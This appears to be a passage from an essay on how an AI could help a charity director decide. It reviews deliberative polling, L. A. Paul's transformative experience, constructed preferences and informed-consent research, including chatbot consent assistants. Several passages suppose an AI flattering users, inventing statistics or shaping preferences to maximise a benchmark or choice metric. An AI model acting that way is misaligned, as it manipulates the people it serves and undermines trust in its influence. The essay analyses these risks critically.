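In Dallas, each of the five subjects, such as immigration or health care, had a 90-minute small-group session and a 90-minute session with experts. The sessions took 15 hours in all, or three hours per subject and about 19 minutes per proposal. There were about 40 groups, so the event needed about 40 moderators, and each participant's share of a moderator's time was about 35 minutes. That figure excludes the time of the experts, polling staff and student helpers described in Stanford News' *Stanford students help bridge political divides* (2019).

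Other events have been similarly long. The Philadelphia event in June 2025 lasted four days and involved about 175 people, according to the Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* (2025). EuroPolis, a poll held before the 2009 European elections, brought 348 people to Brussels from 29 to 31 May to discuss immigration and climate change, according to the *Final Report Summary* published by CORDIS, the EU's research information service.

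In *Participatory Methods Toolkit*, a manual for organisers, Elliott (2005) puts the cost of a deliberative poll at a few hundred thousand dollars to more than a million. The items in the manual's sample budget add up to €145,000 to €280,000, or about €480 to €930 per person for 300 participants, in 2005 prices. Travel and lodging vary most, from €10,000 to €100,000.

The organisers of the Dallas event don't seem to have published its total cost, but flights and three nights in a hotel for more than 500 people probably put it near the top of Elliott's range. WHYY's *Gov. Shapiro visits Philly to kick off ‘deliberative polling’ experiment* reports that paying for participants' travel, rooms and time made the Philadelphia event many times more expensive than an ordinary poll.

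Budgets are easier to find for citizens' assemblies, which also bring ordinary people together to study an issue but end with a joint recommendation. New America's *Dollars for Democracy* reports that a five-weekend assembly in Petaluma, California, cost $450,000. Another, in Fort Collins, Colorado, had nearly $500,000 worth of support, including $150,000 from the city.

### What participants learned and where they moved

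Participants in Dallas answered 46 per cent of seven factual questions correctly before the weekend and 60 per cent after it, according to the organisers' summary, *America in One Room*. That is about one more correct answer per person. The control group improved by one point. The questions covered facts such as the tax rate on capital gains, so they didn't test whether people could apply what they had learned to a new case.

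Opinions moved further. Among Republicans, support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent. Among Democrats, support for a $15 federal minimum wage fell from 82 to 59 per cent, and support for "baby bonds", a government savings fund for every newborn, fell from 62 to 21 per cent.

The two parties started sharply divided on 26 proposals and ended closer together on 22 of them. Partisans who began at opposite extremes moved closer together on all 26. Some of this movement is to be expected, because someone who starts at 0 or 10 can only move inwards, but the change remained clear on all 26 after the researchers subtracted the movement in the control group.

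If new knowledge caused these changes, the people who learned the most should have changed the most. Group averages can't show whether they did, because some participants may have learned facts about trade and tax while others changed their minds after hearing a stranger's story. Seven questions are also too few to measure much of what anyone learned in 15 hours.

### Who chooses the arguments

Whoever writes the briefing and invites the experts decides which arguments participants hear, so an organiser could steer a poll with true facts, just as an AI could steer the director. In *Devenir les ambassadeurs de l'Europe*, Aldrin and Hube (2011) make a similar criticism of Tomorrow's Europe, a 2007 poll of 362 people from all 27 EU countries. They see it as a political instrument that prescribed how participants deliberated and staged a display of pro-European feeling. But participants swung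 against admitting more countries, according to Open Society Foundations, whose institute co-sponsored the event. An organiser promoting the EU would hardly have planned that result.

Opinions in Dallas moved to the left on four subjects and to the right on the economy, which suggests that the event didn't simply push participants in one direction. More than 90 per cent of participants also strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. Neither finding proves that the teaching was balanced, because a briefing could lean left on immigration and right on wages, and participants can't notice that an argument is missing if they have never heard it.

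Who takes part also matters. The Dallas sample contained only registered voters, so no undocumented immigrants joined the debates about undocumented immigrants, though many participants had undocumented relatives or acquaintances. At EuroPolis, 12 per cent of participants took the most extreme position on sending illegal immigrants home, compared with 18 per cent of those who didn't take part. Fewer than a tenth of participants had only a basic education, compared with 31 per cent of Europeans, but CORDIS calls the sample highly representative.

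The test with two AI teachers of opposite leanings would also work for deliberative polls. Two teams of opposite leanings would each write a briefing they considered balanced, and the organisers would give each participant one of the two at random.

### Arguments or company

Participants may also have responded to each other more than to the evidence. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion tends to push groups towards extremes, because members mostly hear arguments for the side already ahead and conform after comparing themselves with each other. Fishkin and colleagues reply that a deliberative poll weakens both effects, because the briefing covers each side and the questionnaire lets people disagree with their group privately. The parties in Dallas did move closer together, whereas Sunstein's theory would predict that partisans move further apart.

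Social pressure or friendliness could still explain some of that. Democrats' and Republicans' ratings of each other's parties rose by 13 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, and people who have come to like their opponents may soften their views without hearing a better argument.

Researchers have tried to separate the effects of information and discussion. Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier polls in which people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. Luskin and Paluck helped run an experiment within a poll in New Haven, Connecticut, about expanding an airport and sharing tax revenue between towns. Half the participants discussed the airport first and the other half revenue sharing, so the researchers could separate the effect of discussing an issue from the effect of everything else about taking part, such as reading beforehand. Discussion explained much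 of the change on one issue but not on the other. The experiment doesn't show whether discussion changed opinions through reasons or through pressure.

Fishkin and colleagues think deliberative polling works partly because people reason more carefully when they expect to justify their views. If so, the director might learn more by telling her trustees before the lesson that she will explain her choice to them afterwards.

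### Ten months later

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed the Dallas participants and the control group again in July 2020. They turned each person's answers on the 26 divisive proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative).

| Subject | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
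| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |

Opinions had largely gone back to where they started, and the lasting effect seemed to disappear when the researchers compared participants with the control group. The warmer feelings towards the other party had faded too. Fishkin and colleagues reply that this doesn't undermine a poll meant to advise a government, because the advice is what people thought while the arguments were fresh. Their reply suits the director if she chooses a grant the same afternoon, but it is less reassuring if she wants a policy on long shots that she would still endorse next year.

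Some effects lasted. After ten months, participants were following the election more closely than the control group and were more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. Their scores on this hadn't risen right after the weekend, so they had apparently kept learning on their own.

In October 2020, 59.5 per cent of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3 per cent for Donald Trump, compared with 44.6 and 40.8 per cent in the control group. The weekend may not account for all of the difference, because participants were more liberal and better educated than the control group from the start. But when the researchers predicted each participant's vote from their background and earlier opinions, people with moderate views still favoured Biden more than predicted.

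### Ten minutes with a chatbot

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, tested whether conversations with AI shift opinions the way deliberative polls do. They took 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. Thirty-six were about how chatbots should behave, and the other 29 were about taxes, benefits, energy and voting.

The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to one topic and one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three-quarters of the participants discussed their topic with the model, and the others chatted about travel. The models had no instructions to argue for a side, unlike those in the persuasion experiments. Conversations about policy lasted ten minutes on average.

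For each proposal, the researchers compared the change in the average rating after the chats with the change in the original poll. Proposals that gained support in the polls tended to do better in the chats too, and this link was statistically clear for the political questions and the questions about chatbots. There was no clear link among people who chatted about travel. The six models had similar effects on opinion, even though participants found some much more accurate and compelling than others.

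The spread of opinion narrowed in the polls but not after the chats. In the polls, the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's ratings vary, fell by 0.13 points on the 0 to 10 scale. After the chats it rose by about 0.1, though this wasn't clearly different from the change in the travel group. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not shrink after the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that AIs may be more inclined than political opponents to tell people what they want to hear, but they haven't tested this.

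### A fair procedure instead of a right answer

Hewitt and colleagues wanted to distinguish good influence from bad without first deciding which political views are right. A standard based on outcomes would require agreement on the right answers, which Americans don't have on questions such as whether to repeal the estate tax. A procedural standard is instead based on how people reached their views. Supporters and opponents of repeal could both accept that reading a balanced briefing, arguing with people who disagree and questioning experts is a fair way to decide.

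In *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, Fishkin and Luskin (2005) also define deliberation by its procedure. They don't require participants to reason from philosophical principles that everyone could accept.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that deliberative polling avoids the main worries about AI influence. They say the process doesn't belong to any party and exposes people to relevant facts. They also say it leaves people free to judge, because those who change their minds do so mainly by recognising reasons they accept. This last claim is the hardest to verify, given the doubts about group pressure.

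They acknowledge that someone still has to choose the briefing material and that the standard comes from Western liberal democracy. Polls also go out of date. The researchers left out immigration, the subject on which the Dallas participants' opinions had shifted most, because the relevant facts had changed since 2019.

### The same average by a different route

Suppose half of a group rates a proposal 3 and the other half rates it 7, for an average of 5. After a balanced discussion, they move to 4.5 and 6.5. If they instead chat with an AI that flatters everyone, the opponents stay at 3 and the supporters go up to 8. The average rises to 5.5 in both cases, but the discussion halves the gap between the two sides and the AI widens it. An AI could also produce the same average by inventing a statistic. So if the shifts after AI chats match those in deliberative polls, that is some evidence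 of good influence, but it can't show that the AI taught people fairly.

For this reason, Hewitt and colleagues don't propose the benchmark as a target for training. A developer who rewarded a model for reproducing the polls' results would be fixing the right answers in advance, which the procedure was meant to avoid. The model might learn to lower support for baby bonds by whatever means worked, and the benchmark would no longer be evidence about the process. Training could also penalise a model that informed people better than the polls had, if that led them to a different conclusion.

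Hewitt and colleagues would instead investigate large mismatches one by one. They would be especially concerned if an AI's influence benefited the company that made it. That could easily happen with some of the 36 proposals about chatbots, such as the one on whether a chatbot may use a person's online activity to personalise its replies.

### Ten minutes or three hours

People in the AI study had ten minutes for a topic with about five proposals, or about two minutes per proposal, compared with 19 minutes in Dallas. They also needed no flights, hotel rooms or moderators. Each Dallas participant spent as much time in sessions as ninety of these conversations take.

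If the director's time is worth $2 a minute, a ten-minute chat costs her $20. Three hours, the time each subject got in Dallas, costs her $360 before any organiser's expenses. Suppose the chat raises her chance of choosing well by two percentage points and the longer procedure raises it by 20. With $11,550 at stake, the chat is worth $231 and the procedure $2,310. The chat gains more per minute, but after subtracting the cost of her time, she gains $211 from the chat and $1,950 from the procedure. She should choose the procedure unless other decisions need those three hours more. Both percentages are guesses, and DeliberationBench can't provide real ones because it measured opinions, not the quality of decisions.

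Much of the expense of a deliberative poll comes from assembling a representative sample of the public, which the director doesn't need. An AI could record her first choice, give her a briefing that a supporter of each grant had checked, let her question two AIs that argue opposite sides, and then ask her to choose again.

Other people's objections are harder to supply. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues study whether automated deliberation can bring some of the benefits to many more people. Software that runs the discussion would remove the cost of a moderator. The director could also ask four trustees to join her for 90 minutes. If their time is worth as much as hers, that adds $720, for a total of $1,080, still less than the $2,310 that the longer procedure was worth.

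## Choosing to become a parent: a decision that information may not settle

If the charity director spends those three hours with her trustees, she will hear facts and arguments. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that for some of life's biggest decisions, words can't supply what the chooser needs. Her main example is whether to have a child. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) gives a short version of the argument, and her book *Transformative Experience* (2014) extends it to other choices.

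### What a childless person can't know

Paul imagines someone who has no children and is free to have one. As parenting guides recommend, they picture life as a parent and life without children, and choose the one they expect to prefer. Decision theory turns this into a rule. For each option, the person multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then picks the option with the highest total. These values can be rough, but the rule can't be applied without them.

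Paul then argues that people can learn what some experiences are like only by having them. She borrows the philosopher Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has always lived in a black-and-white room and knows every scientific fact about colour. When Mary leaves the room and sees red for the first time, she learns what that is like. Until then, Paul adds, she can't know whether the sight will delight or terrify her. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative.

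Paul thinks having a first child is also like this. Babysitting teaches people how to hold a baby, but in her view it doesn't come close to the exhaustion, attachment and hormonal changes of new parenthood. So a childless person can't know what being a parent would be like for them, and can't put even a rough value on it. Without that value, they can't use the rule to decide. The same goes for someone who stays childless because they expect to dislike being a parent. Paul claims only that nobody can make either choice rationally on this basis, not that either choice is wrong.

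Caution doesn't solve the problem, because choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome requires knowing how bad each worst outcome would be. A nervous diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can choose this way because they know what bad fish tastes like. Someone who has never tasted Vegemite, an Australian yeast spread, or anything similar doesn't know how bad it could taste to them, so they can't make the comparison.

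Parenthood may also change what people care about most, which Paul calls being personally transformative. A new parent may come to care less about a career that once mattered more than anything, whereas a first taste of Vegemite rarely changes anyone's life. Even if people could learn in advance what parenthood is like, they would still have to decide whether to judge it by their present values or the ones they would have as parents.

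If Paul is right, an AI could teach a prospective parent enough about the costs, the medical risks and the lost sleep to pass any test on them, and the parent still couldn't compare what their life would be like with a child and without one.

### Asking people who have done it

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) argue in *Expecting the Unexpected* that people can often tell how good an experience is without knowing what it is like. They imagine Mary at a fairground closet that offers an extremely rare experience. Entry is free, and every one of its thousands of visitors has greatly valued it. Mary therefore has good reason to go in, just as most people have good reason to avoid torture without having tried it. People can also learn from similar experiences. A kindergarten teacher who loves looking after children has some evidence about whether they would enjoy being a parent.

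Dougherty and colleagues add that Paul's argument would rule out using decision theory for far more than decisions about having children. A first date has a small chance of leading to parenthood, so under her argument nobody could use decision theory to decide whether to accept one.

Parents disagree much more than the visitors to the closet. Paul cites research in which parents with children at home report lower life satisfaction on average than people without children, but the results are mixed, and in one study fathers were more satisfied. You can still apply decision theory when the evidence is mixed. If 60 per cent of parents like you gain ten points of wellbeing and 40 per cent lose five, your expected gain is four points.

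It is harder to know which parents are like you. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* gives an example based on the work of the philosopher Sarah Moss. Suppose half of all people who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. Someone who might decline one can't assume that their own chance is 50 per cent. People deciding whether to become parents may not even know which of their traits matter.

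Paul also objects to deciding by statistics alone. She imagines Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy but decides against it because of the survey evidence. Paul finds this bizarre, because Sally is ignoring her own feelings. Bykvist (2015), in a review of *Transformative Experience*, replies that if Sally wanted a child in order to be happy, she should use evidence about happiness. That seems right, though such evidence wouldn't help her if she wanted a child for some other reason.

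Bykvist also points out that Paul weakens her claim in the book's afterword, where she accepts that only some features of an experience may matter to its value. Someone who has gone without sleep and been devoted to a vulnerable person may already know enough to roughly judge the value of parenthood. This reply works less well for someone deaf from birth who is considering an implant, because they have no similar experience to draw on.

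### Choosing for other reasons

Paul accepts that people can choose rationally on other grounds. In the past, many had children because they needed an heir or more help on the farm. Someone today might think it good to create a person who will have a happy life. Such reasons can be enough to decide on, unless the experience of parenthood turns out so good or so bad that it outweighs them.

Paul's own solution is to ask instead whether you want to discover what being a parent is like, however it turns out. Bykvist objects that many people, Bykvist included, don't care about such discoveries.

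The director is in an easier position than a prospective parent. She may not know how it feels to spend $55,000 on a programme that saves nobody, but she is choosing mainly for the sake of the people the charity could save. Paul's argument about unknown experiences therefore doesn't stop her from deciding. The problem of changing values could still affect her, because a lesson about risk might change how much she cares about certainty.

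### Values that change with the choice

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) describes struggling for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. He would dislike having less time for his friends, but he has watched some of them become parents and start to value time with their child more. His values could change in the same way, and he would then be glad to have adopted.

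His proposal is to treat himself as a collective of selves with different values, and to give each of them a say. In a simple case with one present self and one later self, the value of a life is

V = w × (present self's rating) + (1 − w) × (later self's rating),

where w is the weight of the present self. Suppose his present self rates life as a parent at 4 out of 10 and life without children at 6. If he adopts, his later self will rate life as a parent at 9. If he doesn't, his values will stay as they are. With equal weights, adopting scores 6.5 and remaining childless scores 6. If the present self has 70 per cent of the weight, adopting scores only 5.5. The answer changes when w reaches 0.6.

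An AI could use other parents' experience to estimate how likely his values are to change. It couldn't look up w, so it would have to ask him about that too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul objected in 2022 that the method treats a person's future selves as if they were other people, and that it assumes a 9 from one self means the same as a 9 from another. Pettigrew has proposed a way to put the ratings on a common scale, but philosophers still disagree about whether any such comparison works.

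Paul and a colleague, Xie, are surveying expectant parents before and after the birth, according to the Templeton Foundation. They want to know whether new parents feel they have learned something profound that they couldn't have learned any other way. The answers will measure what parents feel they have learned, so they can't show whether good teaching could have prepared them. Asking people beforehand to predict their later ratings would be a stronger test.

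### A fully informed adviser

Some philosophers define what is good for a person as what that person would want if fully informed. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives the example of someone who doesn't want to try pineapple but would love the taste. On this view, pineapple is good for that person because they would want it if they knew how it tasted.

This definition would give an AI the clear goal of teaching the director until she chooses what her fully informed self would want for her. In the budget rule, q1 would be the chance that she makes that choice.

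The philosopher Connie Rosati doubts that any such self could give useful advice. One of her two objections, as Norlin (1995) explains in a review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, is that the adviser may care about things that the real person doesn't. A tactless man's adviser would need empathy to understand how the man hurts his friends. But if the man has no empathy himself, he may have no more reason to follow the advice than someone who hates chocolate has to order what a chocolate lover recommends.

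Rosati also objects that nobody could fully appreciate every available life. A life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity each make sense only to a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change character so completely that they would have no settled personality on which to base a preference.

David Sobel made a related argument in 1994. *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of his paper by the writer Gwern, describes two ways the adviser might try out lives. If the adviser remembers each life while living the next, the later lives aren't the ones the real person would lead. Someone who remembers raising a child, for example, can't experience childlessness as a person who never had one does. If the adviser forgets each life before starting the next, the adviser can't compare them all from a single point of view, and the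 verdicts may conflict.

These objections are strongest against an adviser who must never be wrong. Gwern's outline rejects that requirement, and a rough comparison of two lives may be good enough. Norlin adds that Rosati's arguments don't apply to theories that ask only what a person would want if they knew everything they were able to know. An AI could at least aim for that with the director. But if she would choose differently depending on which grant she learned about first, the AI couldn't determine which choice was better by gathering more information.

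### Preferences that people form while answering

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people's preferences can depend on how someone asks about them. In a 1971 experiment, 173 students chose between pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Each bet was worth about $3.95 on average.

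Later, the students named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these students, 73 per cent put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. They seem to have paid more attention to the chance of winning when choosing, and to the size of the prize when naming a price. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

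Psychologists call these constructed preferences, because people appear to work them out on the spot instead of reporting preferences they already had. McCoy and Ullman include preference construction among the difficulties of transformative decisions. The experiment doesn't show that all preferences are constructed. The two bets were almost equal in average value, so the students had little reason to favour either. No change of wording would make many people prefer losing money to winning it.

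The director's grants resemble these bets. If the AI asks which one she would rather fund, she may think about the 99 per cent chance and pick the sure programme. If it asks how much of the budget each deserves, she may think about the 1,200 people and favour the long shot. In the sweater study, too, some of the preferences shoppers stated may not have existed until the AI asked.

The AI can reduce this problem by asking in more than one way. It might ask the director to choose a grant, then ask how high the long shot's chance of success would have to be before she switched. A few days later, it could ask both questions in the opposite order. If she always favours the same grant, the wording probably isn't causing her preference. If her answers conflict, the AI should show her the conflict instead of acting on the latest answer.

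### Facts, reflection and lessons that form a preference

Facts can settle part of the director's question, such as how often programmes like the long shot fail. Other parts need reflection on what she already cares about. She might realise, without learning anything new about the grants, that it doesn't matter to her which charity saves the lives.

But the director may not have an attitude to small chances, in which case reflection has none to uncover. Her attitude might then depend on whether the lesson starts with the 1,200 people, which could lead her to favour long shots, or with the 99 per cent chance of saving nobody, which could lead her to favour safe bets. Both lessons could contain the same facts, and after either one she could pass the same test and sincerely stand by her choice.

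The budget rule fails here. In that rule, q1 is meant to be the chance that she makes a choice she would stand by, but the lesson has created the standard she judges by. An AI could therefore maximise q1 by making her feel strongly about either grant.

The earlier test with two AI teachers could show how often this happens if the teachers covered the same material in different orders. If their pupils chose differently, the AI should tell the director that her answer may depend on how it taught her.

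### When the taught director disagrees with her earlier self

Suppose the director tells the AI in January never to fund a programme that will probably fail. In March, after the lesson, she decides to fund the long shot, so the AI has two conflicting instructions from her.

The best reason to follow the March instruction is that she now knows more. In January she may not have understood that a charity making a hundred such bets would probably succeed at least once. She is also the one who has to answer for the grant now. If the AI overruled her because of what she wanted in January, it would be taking back a decision it gave her because it couldn't settle the question itself.

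But people can also lose values they had good reason to protect. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who is due to inherit a fortune and fears it will change him. He asks his wife to think of him as no longer existing if he loses his ideals. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives another example in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an article about working out what people would want from an AI. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think taking it was an excellent idea, but he doesn't want an AI to count that as a reason to give it to him now.

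The director's happiness with her new view doesn't prove much either. Pettigrew describes Deborah, who has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around 40. The risk will be gone if she waits three months. She can predict that if she doesn't wait, she will probably love the child too much to swap them for any other, but that is a poor reason not to wait. In other cases, no choice will satisfy the later self. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines someone who will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they don't.

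How the director came to change her mind should matter a lot. If she can name a fact she had wrong in January, her March answer should count, because she would probably have given it in January had she known. If she has the same facts but now cares less about certainty, her extra knowledge doesn't show that her new values are better. In that case, the AI should remind her of what she said in January and ask what has changed. If she still wants the long shot, it should normally do as she asks, since the decision is hers.

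The director can also plan for this. In Pettigrew's example, Fernando wants to commit 10 per cent of his future pension payments to charity, knowing that he will later prefer to give the money to his children. The director could likewise tell the AI before the lesson that some instructions must stay in force afterwards, or that she may withdraw them only after a month's delay. This would also limit manipulation. If her latest answer always counted, an AI could get rid of any instruction by teaching her until she withdrew it.

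She is spending the charity's money, so the board could settle the disagreement instead. It would help if some of the trustees had not taken the same lesson, since the AI might have changed their values in the same way.

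## Medical consent: testing what patients have understood

The director's March instruction deserves more weight than her January one only if she understood the lesson in between. Doctors face the same difficulty whenever they explain an operation to a patient, who knows far less than the surgeon but has to make the decision. Medical researchers have worked for decades to measure and improve how much patients understand before they agree.

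### What consent requires

Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement to a treatment or a study after someone has explained it to them. Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*, trace the principle to the Nuremberg Code of 1947 and list five elements. The doctor or researcher must disclose relevant facts, including risks and alternatives. The patient must have the capacity to decide, understand the facts, choose without coercion or persuasion, and make a decision. The rule against persuasion is strict, since many doctors recommend a treatment while they explain it.

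The psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and the psychologist Thomas Grisso divided the capacity to decide into four abilities. A patient should be able to understand the information, appreciate that it applies to them, reason with it to compare the options, and express a choice.

Suppose a man with gangrene in his foot can explain that gangrene spreads and often kills people who refuse surgery. He would get full marks on a written test, but he insists that his own foot is only bruised. He understands the information but doesn't appreciate that it applies to him, so he can't make a sound decision about the operation.

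A test of facts would miss this problem in the director too. She could say correctly that 99 in 100 programmes like the long shot save nobody, and still expect hers to be the exception. The AI could instead ask her what will most likely happen to her own $55,000.

### How much people take in

Tam and colleagues combined 103 studies of people deciding about clinical trials, for themselves or for a child. After ordinary consent, these shares understood each point:

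| Topic | Understood |
|---|---|
| Freedom to leave the trial at any time | 75.8% |
| Risks and side effects | 67.0% |
| That the benefit was uncertain | 62.4% |
| Able to name at least one risk | 54.9% |
| What a placebo is | 53.3% |
| Randomisation | 52.1% |

Nearly half of participants didn't understand randomisation, which means that chance decides which treatment each person gets. Trials are run to learn something that may help future patients, but many participants also have a therapeutic misconception, the belief that the trial exists to give them the best treatment for their own illness. Tam and colleagues defined this slightly differently, as not realising that the treatment might fail, and found it in 37.6 per cent of participants. Some of them may have resembled the man with gangrene, knowing that new drugs often fail but not applying this to themselves.

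The individual studies varied widely, so these averages are rough. For randomisation, the plausible range is 41 to 63 per cent. People did worse on several topics when they had to answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. Fewer people could name a risk the longer researchers waited to ask.

Understanding did not improve over the 30 years the studies cover, despite many attempts to make consent better. Tam and colleagues suggest that trials may have become harder to explain, that researchers may have made too little effort, or that people may already understand as much as they are going to. They also acknowledge they may have had too little data to detect an improvement.

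### Longer talks, simpler forms and videos

In 2004, James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel reviewed trials of ways to improve consent. Longer discussions and tests with feedback had the best results, but few researchers had tried either. Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013), in *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, updated that review with 54 interventions from randomised trials. They calculated an average effect in standard deviations where they could.

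| Remedy | Average effect | Interventions with a clear improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler or better-designed form | 1.73 | 9 of 22 |
| Longer discussion | 0.53 or 1.03 | 3 of 6 |
| Video or computer presentation | 0.30 | 5 of 16 |
| Test with feedback | not calculated | 1 of 3 |

The figure for simpler forms is misleadingly high because it comes mostly from simulations, in which volunteers imagined joining a study. In real studies the average effect was 0.57, and the margin of error included zero. Longer discussion has two figures because the paper's summary and main text give different ones. Even the lower figure would move a median patient to about the 70th percentile. The effect of video could be due to chance.

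Who talks to patients, and how, may matter as much as the extra time. In a trial with 230 cancer patients, those who received a phone call from a specialist nurse scored 83 per cent, against 66 per cent for those who did not. In another trial, with HIV patients, an extra conversation with the doctor who was enrolling them made almost no difference.

In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of a form's length. They took a 21-page form from a real trial of a stroke drug and wrote two simpler versions. They then randomly assigned 334 American adults to read one of the three and answer 14 questions without looking back.

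| Form | Estimated reading time | Questions answered correctly | Named the most common risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 pages | 31 minutes | 65.7% | 31.1% |
| 14 pages | 17.5 minutes | 79.3% | 68.2% |
| 3 pages | 6 minutes | 69.3% | 57.3% |

The 14-page form had shorter sentences, a table of risks and a timeline of clinic visits. Its readers got about two more questions right than readers of the original, with 14 fewer minutes of reading. Readers of the three-page form did about as well as readers of the original in a fifth of the time, so a form that short might suit a director with ten minutes before a meeting. The readers were imagining that they were patients, and they had no staff to question. About 95 per cent felt well informed whichever form they had read, so again their sense of understanding did not show which form had taught them more.

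How a form presents odds can matter too. Nishimura and colleagues describe an online trial with about 3,000 parents, where scores were 49 per cent with plain text and 67 per cent with pictographs, which show numbers as rows of small pictures. Tables didn't help. For the long shot, the AI could show the director 100 small squares with one coloured in.

Video did no better in a recent trial than in the older ones. *Audiovisual Augmentation of Electronic Consent to Improve Consent Rates and Comprehension* (Gouda, Glover and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,535 people deciding whether to join a real study of obesity and heart disease. Everyone received an 11-page text, and three of the four groups also received a 13.5-minute video featuring a doctor, an actor playing a patient, or an animation. Across the groups, 84 to 87 per cent of those who joined got at least five of seven quiz questions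 right, with no clear difference between groups. Only people who joined took the quiz, and most found it easy, so the trial could have missed a small benefit from video.

*Video-enhanced informed consent improves patient comprehension in reverse total shoulder arthroplasty* reports a better result for shoulder surgery. But the researchers assigned patients by operation date, so other changes at the hospital between 2023 and 2025 could have contributed to that result.

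### Explaining it back

In teach-back, the learner explains what they have been told in their own words, and the teacher fills any gaps. *The “teach-back” method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, a small study of gallbladder surgery, gives a script. In the ordinary version, the surgeon asks what questions the patient has, answers them and asks for consent. With teach-back, the surgeon says, "I want to make sure I explained this to you well", and asks the patient to describe the risks, benefits and alternatives. The surgeon then corrects specific mistakes and checks again.

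The ordinary version helps only patients who know what they have missed. In the teach-back script, the surgeon also takes responsibility for any confusion as a failure to explain, which may make it easier for the patient to admit being confused. An AI could use the same wording with the director.

*Interventions to Improve Patient Comprehension in Informed Consent* (Glaser, Nouri and Fernandez, 2020) reviewed 52 studies of consent to medical and surgical procedures. The reviewers concluded that interactive methods seemed to work best, particularly those with teach-back or a test followed by feedback. But nearly half of the studies had a high risk of bias in how they measured comprehension, and the 52 studies varied too much for the reviewers to calculate an average effect.

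One of the clearest results for testing comes from a 1983 trial that Nishimura and colleagues include. In it, 100 elderly volunteers took a quiz about a study, and one group repeated the quiz up to three times if they got anything wrong. That group reached 89 per cent, against 69 per cent for the others. Many other trials of testing have a weaker design because they retest only the people who fail the first test. Some of those people failed through bad luck and would have scored higher the next time without any teaching.

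Gains from testing can also last. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* summarises a trial in which spinal surgery patients took a knowledge test with feedback and still did better six months after the operation. But in a 2021 survey that the same review cites, only 17 per cent of hospital doctors in training said they routinely used teach-back when sending patients home.

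A patient with a good memory can repeat an explanation without being able to use it, so the AI should still test the director on a new grant. If she took two minutes to explain back each of the six ideas, that would add 12 minutes, or $24 of her time.

### Language models as consent assistants

A language model can give patients the longer discussion that doctors often don't have time for. *Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies, only a few of them randomised trials with patients. In one of these trials, by Aydin and colleagues, patients due to have a heart scan called coronary angiography asked an early version of ChatGPT about it. They understood the risks better than patients who had spoken only to a doctor, but were no more satisfied.

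Chung and colleagues had men use ChatGPT before a vasectomy consultation. Their consultations averaged 7.7 minutes, compared with 10.6 for the others, and clinicians rated their understanding at 8.8 out of 10, compared with 6.7. However, a clinician's impression is weaker evidence than a test, and the three minutes saved don't account for the time the men spent using ChatGPT beforehand.

Several trials have measured patients' feelings instead of their knowledge. Gan, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT’s role in alleviating anxiety in total knee arthroplasty consent process*, followed 55 people having a knee replacement. For half of them, staff typed the patient's questions into ChatGPT, and the surgeon checked and explained the answers. These patients were less anxious after giving consent and more satisfied with the explanation, rating it 4.22 out of 5, compared with 3.43 in the other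 group. Nobody tested what the patients had understood, so they could have been calmer because they understood the risks or because they hadn't taken them in. The ASCO Post, a cancer news outlet, describes a 2026 trial with prostate cancer patients that also focused on anxiety, along with clinicians' workload.

Language models can also rewrite consent forms. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* reports that GPT-4 lowered the reading level of forms from 15 medical centres from that of a university student to about that of a 14-year-old. But the review found no study showing that such documents improved comprehension or decisions. In a Korean study of liver surgery, a model's edits shortened the sentences, but reviewers gave the edited descriptions of risk lower marks.

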